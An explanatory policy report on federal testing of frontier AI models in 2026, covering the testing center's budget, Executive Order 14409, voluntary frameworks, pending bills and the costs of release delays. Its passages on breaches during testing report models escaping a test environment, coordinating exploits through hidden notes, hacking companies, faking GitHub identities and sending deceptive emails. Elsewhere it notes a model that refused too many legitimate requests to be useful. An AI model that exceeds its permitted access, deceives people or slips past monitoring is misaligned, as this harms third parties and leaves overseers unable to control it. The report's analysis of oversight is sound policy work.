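Expert committees write most international standards, and a delegation that brings a working test method has an advantage over one that only raises objections. If foreign buyers later require the American method, American products may already comply, but if they require a different one, American companies will have to retest or redesign their products. Because this argument is about exports, it would hold even if American models stayed well ahead.

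We should then expect committees to choose British, European or Chinese methods over American ones, and American companies to lose time or sales as a result. None of the letters contains an example. The closest is OpenAI's statement that it was the first American company to sign the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. But the European Union has this influence because OpenAI wants European customers, and having an American testing center did not prevent it.

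The Software & Information Industry Association, the trade group that signed the 2026 funding letter, unintentionally raises another difficulty. Its statement in the Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) calls NIST's international influence "unmatched" but complains that the British institute has ten times the center's staff and funding. If both are true, the center's budget cannot be the source of that influence. The association could reply that NIST's influence rests on a reputation built over decades, which would fade slowly. That is plausible, but it would also make the damage hard to detect until it was far advanced.

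### Lost talent

Frazier's main concern was staffing. The government was already short of AI specialists when the layoffs loomed. The Biden administration had reported hiring 250 by October 2024 and planned to recruit more than 500 in the year to September 2025. Frazier also expected the layoffs to make researchers reconsider joining the government because of the lack of job security.

The center was especially vulnerable to staff cuts. Agencies can most easily dismiss employees in their first year or so, and Meyer pointed out that most of the center's staff were that new. Dismissing recent hires could have removed nearly everyone at the center, whereas an older agency would have lost only its junior people.

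Replacing federal AI testers would be difficult. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the maximum that most federal employees can, and senior researchers five times as much or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The group proposes a laboratory funded by the Commerce Department but run by an outside organization, so that federal pay scales wouldn't apply. Recent laboratories of this type have taken about 18 months to set up, a long time given how quickly AI changes.

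Later events support only part of the prediction. NIST dismissed 73 people, far fewer than the 497 in the reported plan, and the center went on to complete more than 40 evaluations. Frazier had compared the loss of some 500 "AI experts" with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022, but many of the employees in the plan worked on semiconductors or other things, so the comparison exaggerated the harm of an already bad plan.

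Leadership has been a bigger problem. The administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and replaced him with Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), in The Daily Signal, quotes a Commerce spokesman who said Fall would bring the leadership needed to ensure that America "leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models". Fall left three months later, and the director of NIST took over as the center's acting director. Any researcher at a leading developer who is considering a job at the center will have noticed how Burns's appointment ended.

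Supporters of the layoffs could say that removing cautious officials speeds up AI. Frazier anticipated this and replied that NIST does technical work for policies that others set, so removing its staff would not change the strategy. A better objection is that an expert who leaves NIST for an American AI company still works on American AI, and may do more there for the country's technical lead. The government loses someone who can judge the companies' claims, but that harms competitiveness only if one of the other arguments for public testing is sound.

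Some of the most alarming talk in 2025 was about a different agency. Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) described cuts at the National Science Foundation, which pays for early research that companies have little incentive to support. In the 1990s, the foundation funded work on reinforcement learning, a technique behind today's chatbots. Some universities paused graduate admissions after the foundation's first dismissals. The cuts seriously threaten the supply of AI researchers, and saving the testing center would do almost nothing about that.

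### An accident and its aftermath

Testing can also serve as insurance against panic. If an untested model caused a disaster, Congress might pass much harsher rules than anyone is proposing now. If those rules cost the industry $10 billion, a testing office with a $10 million annual budget would pay for itself by lowering the annual chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. This estimate excludes developers' testing costs, but also the harm to victims.

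This idea got a partial test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Representative Jay Obernolte told a House hearing that week that the incident underlined the urgency of the center's mission, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. On July 23 he and five colleagues introduced a bill for federal oversight of frontier models, which LegiScan lists as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). At the end of the month, Public Citizen's open letter *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) demanded an investigation and complained that AI companies faced no legally binding safety standards.

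So an accident does bring quick demands for stricter rules. It is less clear whether this one changed the legislation, because Obernolte and one of his co-sponsors had already circulated a draft federal AI law in June. The incident also strengthened the case for a voluntary tester, a milder reaction than the argument implies.

The larger weakness is that government testing might not have helped. OpenAI already had an agreement with the center. Ogles asked in his letter how companies could better secure the environments in which they develop and test models, which suggests the trouble began in those environments. A check shortly before release comes too late if a model escapes during development, and every extra round of testing is another opportunity for something to go wrong. To prevent this kind of accident, officials would have to inspect the developer's own security much earlier.

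### Whether companies want a weak tester

The industry's support for public testing may be self-interested, because a testing body without regulatory powers can make a regulator seem unnecessary. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes OpenAI's chief executive visiting Washington in June 2026 to ask for more money for testing at the Commerce Department. He also asked lawmakers to reject any requirement that the government approve a model before release.

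The details of OpenAI's plan give this reading some support. Once the center had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by it before release. The center could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that the center had the capacity to keep up. An understaffed center would miss deadlines, and developers would still be exempt from state laws on the same risks.

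But OpenAI has asked Congress to give the government's tester more scientists. A company that wanted a weak tester would not do that, since each good hire makes the tester less likely to miss a deadline. OpenAI would also require developers to publish the findings and explain how they responded, and it opposes blanket protection from liability. AI companies do not all agree. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that fails government tests.

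Companies would have signed most of these letters whether they expected better measurement or merely lighter regulation, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that the center makes American AI more competitive.

### The size of the center

The center's $10 million annual budget is less than a fifth of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI research and measurement, and about half a percent of the agency's $1.85 billion budget. Frazier mentions Stargate, a private project to invest up to $500 billion in data centers, which is 50,000 times the center's annual budget. The technical lead of the United States seems unlikely to depend on an office of this size.

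The objection is weaker for security, where a small team can find a flaw in a product that millions of people use. It is strongest for standards and shared measurement, which take years of steady work on many subjects. Even the small pilot of the laboratory that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

Republicans in charge of science policy seem to accept that the center is too small. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the July hearing that it could "certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte's bill to make the center permanent would authorize $20 million a year. He thinks it needs closer to $100 million, though he withdrew an amendment to that effect. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* suggests that the proposed increases may be too small.

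A testing office too small to help the industry much can slow developers down only if they have to wait for its results, in which case every staff shortage becomes a delay. The center now has agreements with five developers, which leaves it about $2 million a year for each, and any testing of Chinese models has to come out of the same budget.

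## Who should test, and whether testing should be required

People on different sides of the AI regulation debate often agree that someone outside the company should test the most capable models, but not on who should do it or whether a developer may refuse. The Trump administration had to take a position on both questions in the spring of 2026, after an American company built a model and judged it too dangerous to put on general sale.

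### From Mythos Preview to a signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic itself decided to keep the model from the public and give it to selected organizations, which could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who was not sure that every AI company would have been as responsible about when to release a model.

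The government had no procedure for a model like this. Its testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could examine one if the developer agreed. No agency was responsible for deciding when a model's hacking ability became a national concern, or which banks and hospitals should get early access. In early May the center signed agreements with three more developers. Axios called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for fast innovation without guardrails. Trump planned to sign an executive order on May 21.

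He called it off that day over fears for the American lead, and the version he signed on June 2 cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30. If the best Chinese models were six months behind, a 90-day wait would use up half the American lead in models on sale, and a 30-day wait would use up a sixth. The revision therefore largely answered the objection about delay. It did less to address the fear that voluntary review would become a requirement to get permission, because a short review can be made compulsory as easily as a long one.

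### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump gave officials 60 days to design the review. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge. They must consult several White House officials and the director of NIST, but the text does not mention the testing center itself. The process has five steps:

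1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well a model can hack, and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model reaches that level. It can do this while the model is still under development.
3. If the model does, the developer may give officials access to it for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and security.
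4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely. The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The director of the NSA has the most important role, but the text is unclear about how far it extends. It directs the agencies to determine the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that the director also decides whether each model reaches it. It will probably work that way in practice, since few people outside the security agencies can see the benchmarks.

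Reports differ on when the 30 days end. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, says they end at public release. Under the order, they end on the date a developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it the same way. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1, officials could have it from September 1, two months before the public. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so the whole process can delay a public launch by more than 30 days. A developer that would have staged its release anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, loses less time.

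The order sets no pass mark, imposes no penalty for ignoring the results and provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined the covered models too narrowly or the review was too short.

### Breaches during testing

While officials worked on the details, AI models broke into several companies' computers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes a later account by two OpenAI researchers, who traced the trouble to early May. Autonomous agents were struggling to complete security tasks in an evaluation of an unreleased model, and they began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository.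 Over time, they used the notes to share partial exploits and divide up the work.

Hugging Face then had to use a Chinese model to respond to the attack, because an American one refused too many requests to be useful. Five Democratic senators mention this in an August letter to the administration, published by Sen. Mark Warner's office as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). It shows that American developers can lose a customer because of strict safeguards when their product is most useful.

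About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August. Irregular, a private testing company, had misconfigured an evaluation and accidentally given Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. The model found a flaw in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorized changes.

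Government testers had trouble too. According to Nolan, Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity evaluations in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. Its researchers still do not fully understand why the models acted against real targets.

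All of these incidents happened during tests, so a tester's own security matters as much as its knowledge of AI.

### The framework of August

Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported on August 3 that the administration had finalized its tests, days after OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures. Officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies the next day. They had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about its design comes from unnamed people.

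According to those accounts, the framework covers state-of-the-art closed models, which their developers do not make available for download, if they pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days, and several agencies review it together. Officials asked for versions as close to launch as possible.

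Testing a nearly finished model makes sense if the aim is to find flaws in the product, because results from an early version may no longer apply to the one customers get. But testing that late misses much of the chance to catch dangerous behavior during development. The June order does expressly allow developers to ask about unfinished models.

Officials would reportedly keep submitted models in high-security environments, log access to them in detail and limit the developer's own employees' use of them. If so, the review could cost the developer a month of sales and also slow its work on the next model, because its researchers would have less access to the finished one. That would strengthen the argument that testing harms the technical lead. But the restriction would also close a gap, because an unreleased model can do damage inside the company that built it.

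The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and Nolan reports two opposite views of how this affects competition. Some observers think it helps companies catch up with the leaders because they face fewer obstacles. Some people in the open-weight business fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". That preference could be significant among hospitals or banks that want reassurance, but probably not among start-ups choosing a model on price.

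The exclusion also means that the framework doesn't cover the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials. Their developers were never likely to submit them to a voluntary American review, so testers have to examine them after release, as the center did with GLM-5.2.

### The voluntary pact of September

On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement on how the companies would police themselves. China's state broadcaster listed its four layers in 央视新闻's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026):

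- Each company sets up controls to monitor its models and stop them from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside body assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board checks that the company has dealt with every problem found.

The pact covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, so it is broader than the June order. It also includes Meta, which is not one of the five developers that have agreements with the center.

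Trump called the pact "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. They quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who is skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expects the consequences of hacking incidents to grow as models improve.

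Internal controls work only if managers act on what their staff find. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pressed for faster testing. An outside auditor would have helped if it could see those warnings and report them to someone other than the executives. The board committee is meant to receive such reports.

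Trump said he was considering a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In early December, a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. The deadline makes the commitment more serious, but it leaves developers very little time to choose an auditor carefully.

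### Security agencies

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, so it is among the organizations best qualified to judge whether a model can hack. It has much less experience with biology and chemistry, and the order does not include tests in either field.

The NSA's independence is more doubtful. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The agency also has a conflict of interest. Its spies can use software flaws that nobody else knows about, so when a new model finds one, some officials may want to keep it secret even though everyone who uses the software needs it fixed. The order partly addresses this with a Treasury-led clearinghouse that finds flaws and coordinates repairs, but the NSA also helps run it.

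Both supporters and opponents of regulation criticize the present arrangement. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants AI governance in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Moving the tests to a civilian agency would satisfy Trahan but probably not Thierer.

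Security agencies can start quickly because they already have classified facilities and cleared staff. Without new money, though, a busy agency may have to limit testing to what its current staff can handle, and may complete much less than 30 days of work during a 30-day access period. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about AI models would attract attackers.

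### The civilian center

The center covers the widest range of models and dangers, including foreign open-weight models and biological and chemical risks. It averaged about two evaluations a month between its first agreements and May 2026. Specialists from other agencies can supply the classified knowledge that its staff lack.

It would need more people to test every model in the framework. It is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so officials there might not welcome a bad result for a company whose products they are trying to sell abroad. That conflict of interest seems milder than the NSA's, because a dangerous flaw discovered after export would embarrass the same officials.

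The June order has left developers unsure who is in charge. In their August letter, the five senators asked the administration to explain the roles of the center, the NSA, CISA and several other offices in evaluating models and deciding on restrictions. This uncertainty is expensive because a company may have to prepare for questions from every office. Developers would spend less if they submitted a model once, to the center, and the center passed the hacking tests to the NSA.

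### Federally funded research centers

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding an outside check to the existing review. The Defense Department would choose assessors from the federally funded research and development centers, which work for a government sponsor under long-term contracts but are not part of it. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

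Under this plan, the assessors would check the evaluations, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing the cloud computing services it uses. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. A power company left off the list could then see why, which it cannot under the June order.

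These centers have the necessary expertise and secure buildings, and have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies that run the review. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money and would be more independent of developers than a hired auditor. But they would be less independent of the security agencies than the proposal suggests, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay the people who check the NSA's work. A sponsor outside the Defense Department, or a rule that assessors report disagreements to Congress, would help.

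The federation concedes that adding another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centers already have contracts, staff and facilities. The delay would depend on whether the centers worked alongside the agencies or after them. If assessors reviewed the benchmarks once and then checked only a sample of results, most models would not have to wait. The plan would not widen coverage, since developers could still decline to take part.

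### Private evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Organizations like METR and Irregular can pay more and hire faster than the government, and several of them can work at once. They may be the only way to test many models without long queues. In their August letter, the senators asked whether such outside experts could take part in the government's benchmarking, and under what legal authority.

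A private evaluator can see only what the developer agrees to show it. If the developer also chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to avoid upsetting its client, and the September pact does little to change that. Congress or an agency could leave testing to private evaluators but assign them to companies or pay them from a common fund.

Private testers also lack routine access to government secrets about weapons, which matters more for biological tests than for hacking tests. As the Irregular case shows, a company that tests hacking ability needs to demonstrate that its test environment is secure before anyone gives it a powerful model.

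### Testing required by law

Changing who does the testing does not help if a developer refuses to be tested. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory and to let the government, not the companies, set the standards. They also want states to keep the right to set stricter requirements.

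A law could help competitiveness by making the government more predictable. The five senators argue that customers will avoid building on American models if officials can suddenly restrict those models under undisclosed rules, as happened with two Anthropic models in June. A known test with a fixed deadline and a right of appeal might burden a developer less than a voluntary system backed by unpredictable threats. This is a good argument for a statute, although a statute could be predictable and still require slow or outdated tests.

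Two of the bills most often mentioned in this debate would do different things. The Congressional Research Service cites H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, as an example of a bill requiring evaluation of certain models before deployment. As its title indicates, it mainly concerns discrimination, which is outside the center's mandate. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is more relevant here because it would set out transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models.

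The most promising Senate effort before the November election was a negotiation among Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the majority leader. They discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks then stalled, and Cruz said a committee could take up the bill only after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

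Other members had their own proposals:

- Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026).
- Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants an evaluation program in the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported.
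- Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for the certification of new models and a new federal agency, while Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.
- Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that includes a federal testing role, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes.

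*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals that had emerged by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they divide the work differently.

| Proposal | Who would test | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
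| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would cover the most. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before public release, so they would have some chance of noticing trouble like OpenAI's as it developed. This would require many well-paid evaluators, who might come to see things a company's way after years inside it. The draft would also let the center limit how fast a developer's models improve. That could affect the American technical lead far more than a month of testing, so people worried about China have more reason to object to this power than to the evaluators.

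The MONITOR Act is the clearest case of licensing. Private verification organizations could expand faster than a government office, but developers would have to wait for approval, and a shortage of evaluators would delay releases. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so it would be easier to adapt as models change, but developers would know less about what could lead the government to block a model.

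Speed is also a problem for the SAFE AI Act. The Act's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in July 2027, developers would not face the full system until January 2029.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the prospects of mandatory testing. Bills that do not pass before then will have to be reintroduced. Trump could still veto a new bill, and at the end of September he still opposed federal legislation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so supporters need Republican votes. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Trahan is still talking to Jay Obernolte, who helped lead the original FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined the new version.

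The September pact offers a possible compromise, because the text Trump signed says "it may make sense to codify" its steps over time. Congress could begin by requiring the outside audits that the companies have already promised. State laws may be harder to settle. The Cruz-Klobuchar draft would have overridden them, but none of the three December proposals would displace stronger state laws. Developers that want a single national standard would have to accept a federal test without getting that standard, and many may prefer to keep the voluntary system.

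## What testing before release costs developers and what they gain from it

People who want to require federal testing and people who want less of it both make assumptions about how long developers have to wait, but until the summer of 2026 they had very little evidence. The government's testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May of that year, some of them on unreleased models. No published account of these evaluations mentions that one delayed a launch.

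The lack of public complaints is limited evidence that the center's 40 tests did not delay American launches. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains that the center's agreements also cover models already on sale, and the center tests Chinese models too. An unknown share of the 40 tests therefore could not have delayed an American launch. A company whose launch was delayed by a week would also have had little reason to complain publicly about an agency it expected to deal with again.

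### The delay to GPT-5.6

The best-documented delay is that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI began previewing the model for officials in late May 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. On June 26 the company released it to only about 20 government-approved organizations, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Everyone else got it on July 9. If the model was otherwise ready on June 26, the general launch came 13 days late.

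The center did further testing before the general launch, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch at the government's request. The law did not require OpenAI to get approval. A White House official told Axios that the government had not cleared the model, because "no such permission is required or granted", and that the timing was up to the company. But the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic earlier that month, so OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse the request. It is therefore fair to count the delay as a burden of government review.

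The government's request may have delayed the launch by less than 13 days. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, says that four private testing organizations had access from June 3 and worked for more than a month, so they were still testing for at least a week after the limited release. If OpenAI would have waited for them anyway, the request delayed the launch by less than a week. If they kept testing only because the launch had slipped, the request caused the full 13-day delay. The month of government previews before June 26 probably caused little delay, since OpenAI was still preparing the model.

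OpenAI's main complaint was that the restrictions kept its best tools from businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. The defenders matter most here, because OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. Two weeks without such a tool could leave some flaws unfixed for longer.

The effect on American competitiveness is harder to see. Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week of OpenAI's launch, so if OpenAI had lost a customer who didn't want to wait, the sale could still have gone to another American company.

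### How a wait affects the American lead

If the best American models are eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, a 30-day release delay equals about an eighth of that lead and a 90-day delay equals over a third. GPT-5.6's 13-day delay equals about a twentieth. These are shares of the lead in models on sale, not in research.

Suppose an American developer finishes a major model every four months. A 30-day review of every model would move its releases from January, May and September to February, June and October. The releases would still be four months apart, so customers would still be only a month behind after nine of them, and the country would not fall three months further behind every year.

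The multiplication is correct only if each wait also delays work on the next model. That could happen if the developer needs revenue from the release to pay for computing power, or needs user complaints to learn what to fix. If each wait lasts *w* days and a share *f* of it carries over to the next model, release *n* is late by *w* + (*n* − 1) × *f* × *w* days. The ninth release comes nearly three years after the first.

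| Share of each wait that carries over | Ninth release with a 30-day wait | Ninth release with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days late | 90 days late |
| A tenth | 54 days late | 162 days late |
| Half | 150 days late | 450 days late |
| All | 270 days late | 810 days late |

An eight-month lead is about 240 days. A 30-day wait before each release would use up half of that lead by the ninth release only if more than a third of each wait carried over to later releases. With a 90-day wait, about 4 percent would be enough. Cutting the limit from 90 days to 30, as President Trump did in June, therefore matters more than the threefold difference suggests.

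Nobody has measured how much of a wait before release carries over to a developer's later models. The share is probably small for a large developer, which can raise money and learn from early users before a model goes on sale. The 20 or so organizations with early access to GPT-5.6 could report problems during the 13-day wait, and one outside user told his followers that he had been testing it "for months". A start-up that needs this month's sales to pay for next month's training would lose more.

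A federal review delays release less if it overlaps with the company's own tests. If a developer still has 20 days of testing to do when officials receive the model, a 30-day review adds only 10 days. If a tenth of each 10-day delay carried over to later releases, the ninth release would be 18 days late. But the August framework reportedly calls for models as close to launch as possible, when the company has the least testing left to do. Officials could increase the overlap by starting with an earlier version and checking only the changes at the end.

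The effect of a wait also depends on what the developer may do during it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a minimum testing period before a developer can use a new model internally for anything except safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. More of this wait would carry over to later models, because developers use their newest models to help build them. The proposal would not block the training of later versions, partly because a block would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The August framework reportedly restricts employees' use of a model under review, so it may already have some of the same effect.

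All these figures hold only if Chinese developers keep to their present pace. If they speed up, the lead will shrink whether or not American developers delay their releases, and a fixed 30-day delay will take up a larger share of the remaining lead.

### Staff, computing power and uncertainty

No developer has published the number of staff hours it spends on government tests, but in the summer of 2025, OpenAI's engineers met the British testers about once a week and built special versions of its systems for them. If ten engineers who each cost $1 million a year worked full-time on a test for a month, their time would cost about $830,000. That would be a negligible expense for a company that trains frontier models, but it might be significant for a small developer.

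The government has spent a modest amount per test. From August 2024, when it made its first agreements, to May 2026, the center received about $17 million. Even if it had spent all of that on its 40 or more evaluations, each would have cost about $400,000, not counting the cost of specialists from other agencies.

Developers spend far more time and computing power on their own tests. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 an hour, this one kind of test on one family of models would cost more than $1.4 million, which abolishing the center would not save.

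Classified testing means extra preparation for developers. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a memo for the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), advises them to consider which employees need security clearances, plan how to protect their trade secrets and allow for up to 30 days of government access. It also advises customers to prepare for delays. The memo warns that a company that declines to take part may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Some developers could therefore lose more by refusing the test than by taking it.

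The worst burden on developers in 2026 may have been uncertainty. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 but did not expect officials to approve each customer. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) describes executives' frustration with conflicting directives from the White House and the Commerce Department. Even after officials briefed them on the August framework, companies did not know how long a review would take or who would see their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

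A company facing a fixed 30-day review can submit its model 30 days before it wants to launch, and book advertising and servers for that date. If the review could take anywhere from a week to three months, the company has to leave those servers idle or risk disappointing customers. Officials could set a deadline and keep to it, which would remove most of this cost without shortening the tests.

### Delays that developers chose

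Developers themselves chose the largest known safety delays of 2026, leaving aside the export order against Anthropic, which was not a test. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its internal safety rules. It slowed Astra's development and told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

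OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. New monitoring systems used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as it took to run the models they monitored. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays".

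Astra came out on September 3, 27 days after the announcement. By then OpenAI had isolated its research systems more strictly and required a check of the model's behavior before employees could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the first users were a limited set of organizations and that paying customers would follow within days. By the end of the month, OpenAI had slowed the rollout of another model because tests had revealed worrying autonomous behavior, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (2026).

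Anthropic went further in November and delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he could extend it if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

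A late start to pretraining can push back every model that follows, so a six-week delay at that stage may slow Anthropic's technical progress more than several 30-day waits before release would. The company evidently thought the added safety was worth the delay.

Developers might find a government delay harder to accept than their own pause of the same length. Amodei can end Anthropic's pause as soon as it seems too costly, and he knows what his staff are trying to fix. A developer waiting for officials may not know how long they will take or what they are looking for. The companies did pause under some outside pressure, however, after embarrassing security incidents and while Congress was discussing new laws.

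Developers worry about pausing while their competitors continue. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause training under certain conditions, arguing in its revised policy that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. A review that applied to every American developer would address this problem within the United States, but it would not cover Chinese developers. This may be why a company that has just delayed its own model is also urging the government to arrange pauses in training.

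OpenAI's pause in August also suggests that some testing could save developers at least as much as it costs them. The company had to stop work and rebuild parts of its research systems after the attack on Hugging Face. If outsiders had inspected those systems in the spring, OpenAI might have made the same repairs gradually, without halting so much training at once.

### What developers say they gained

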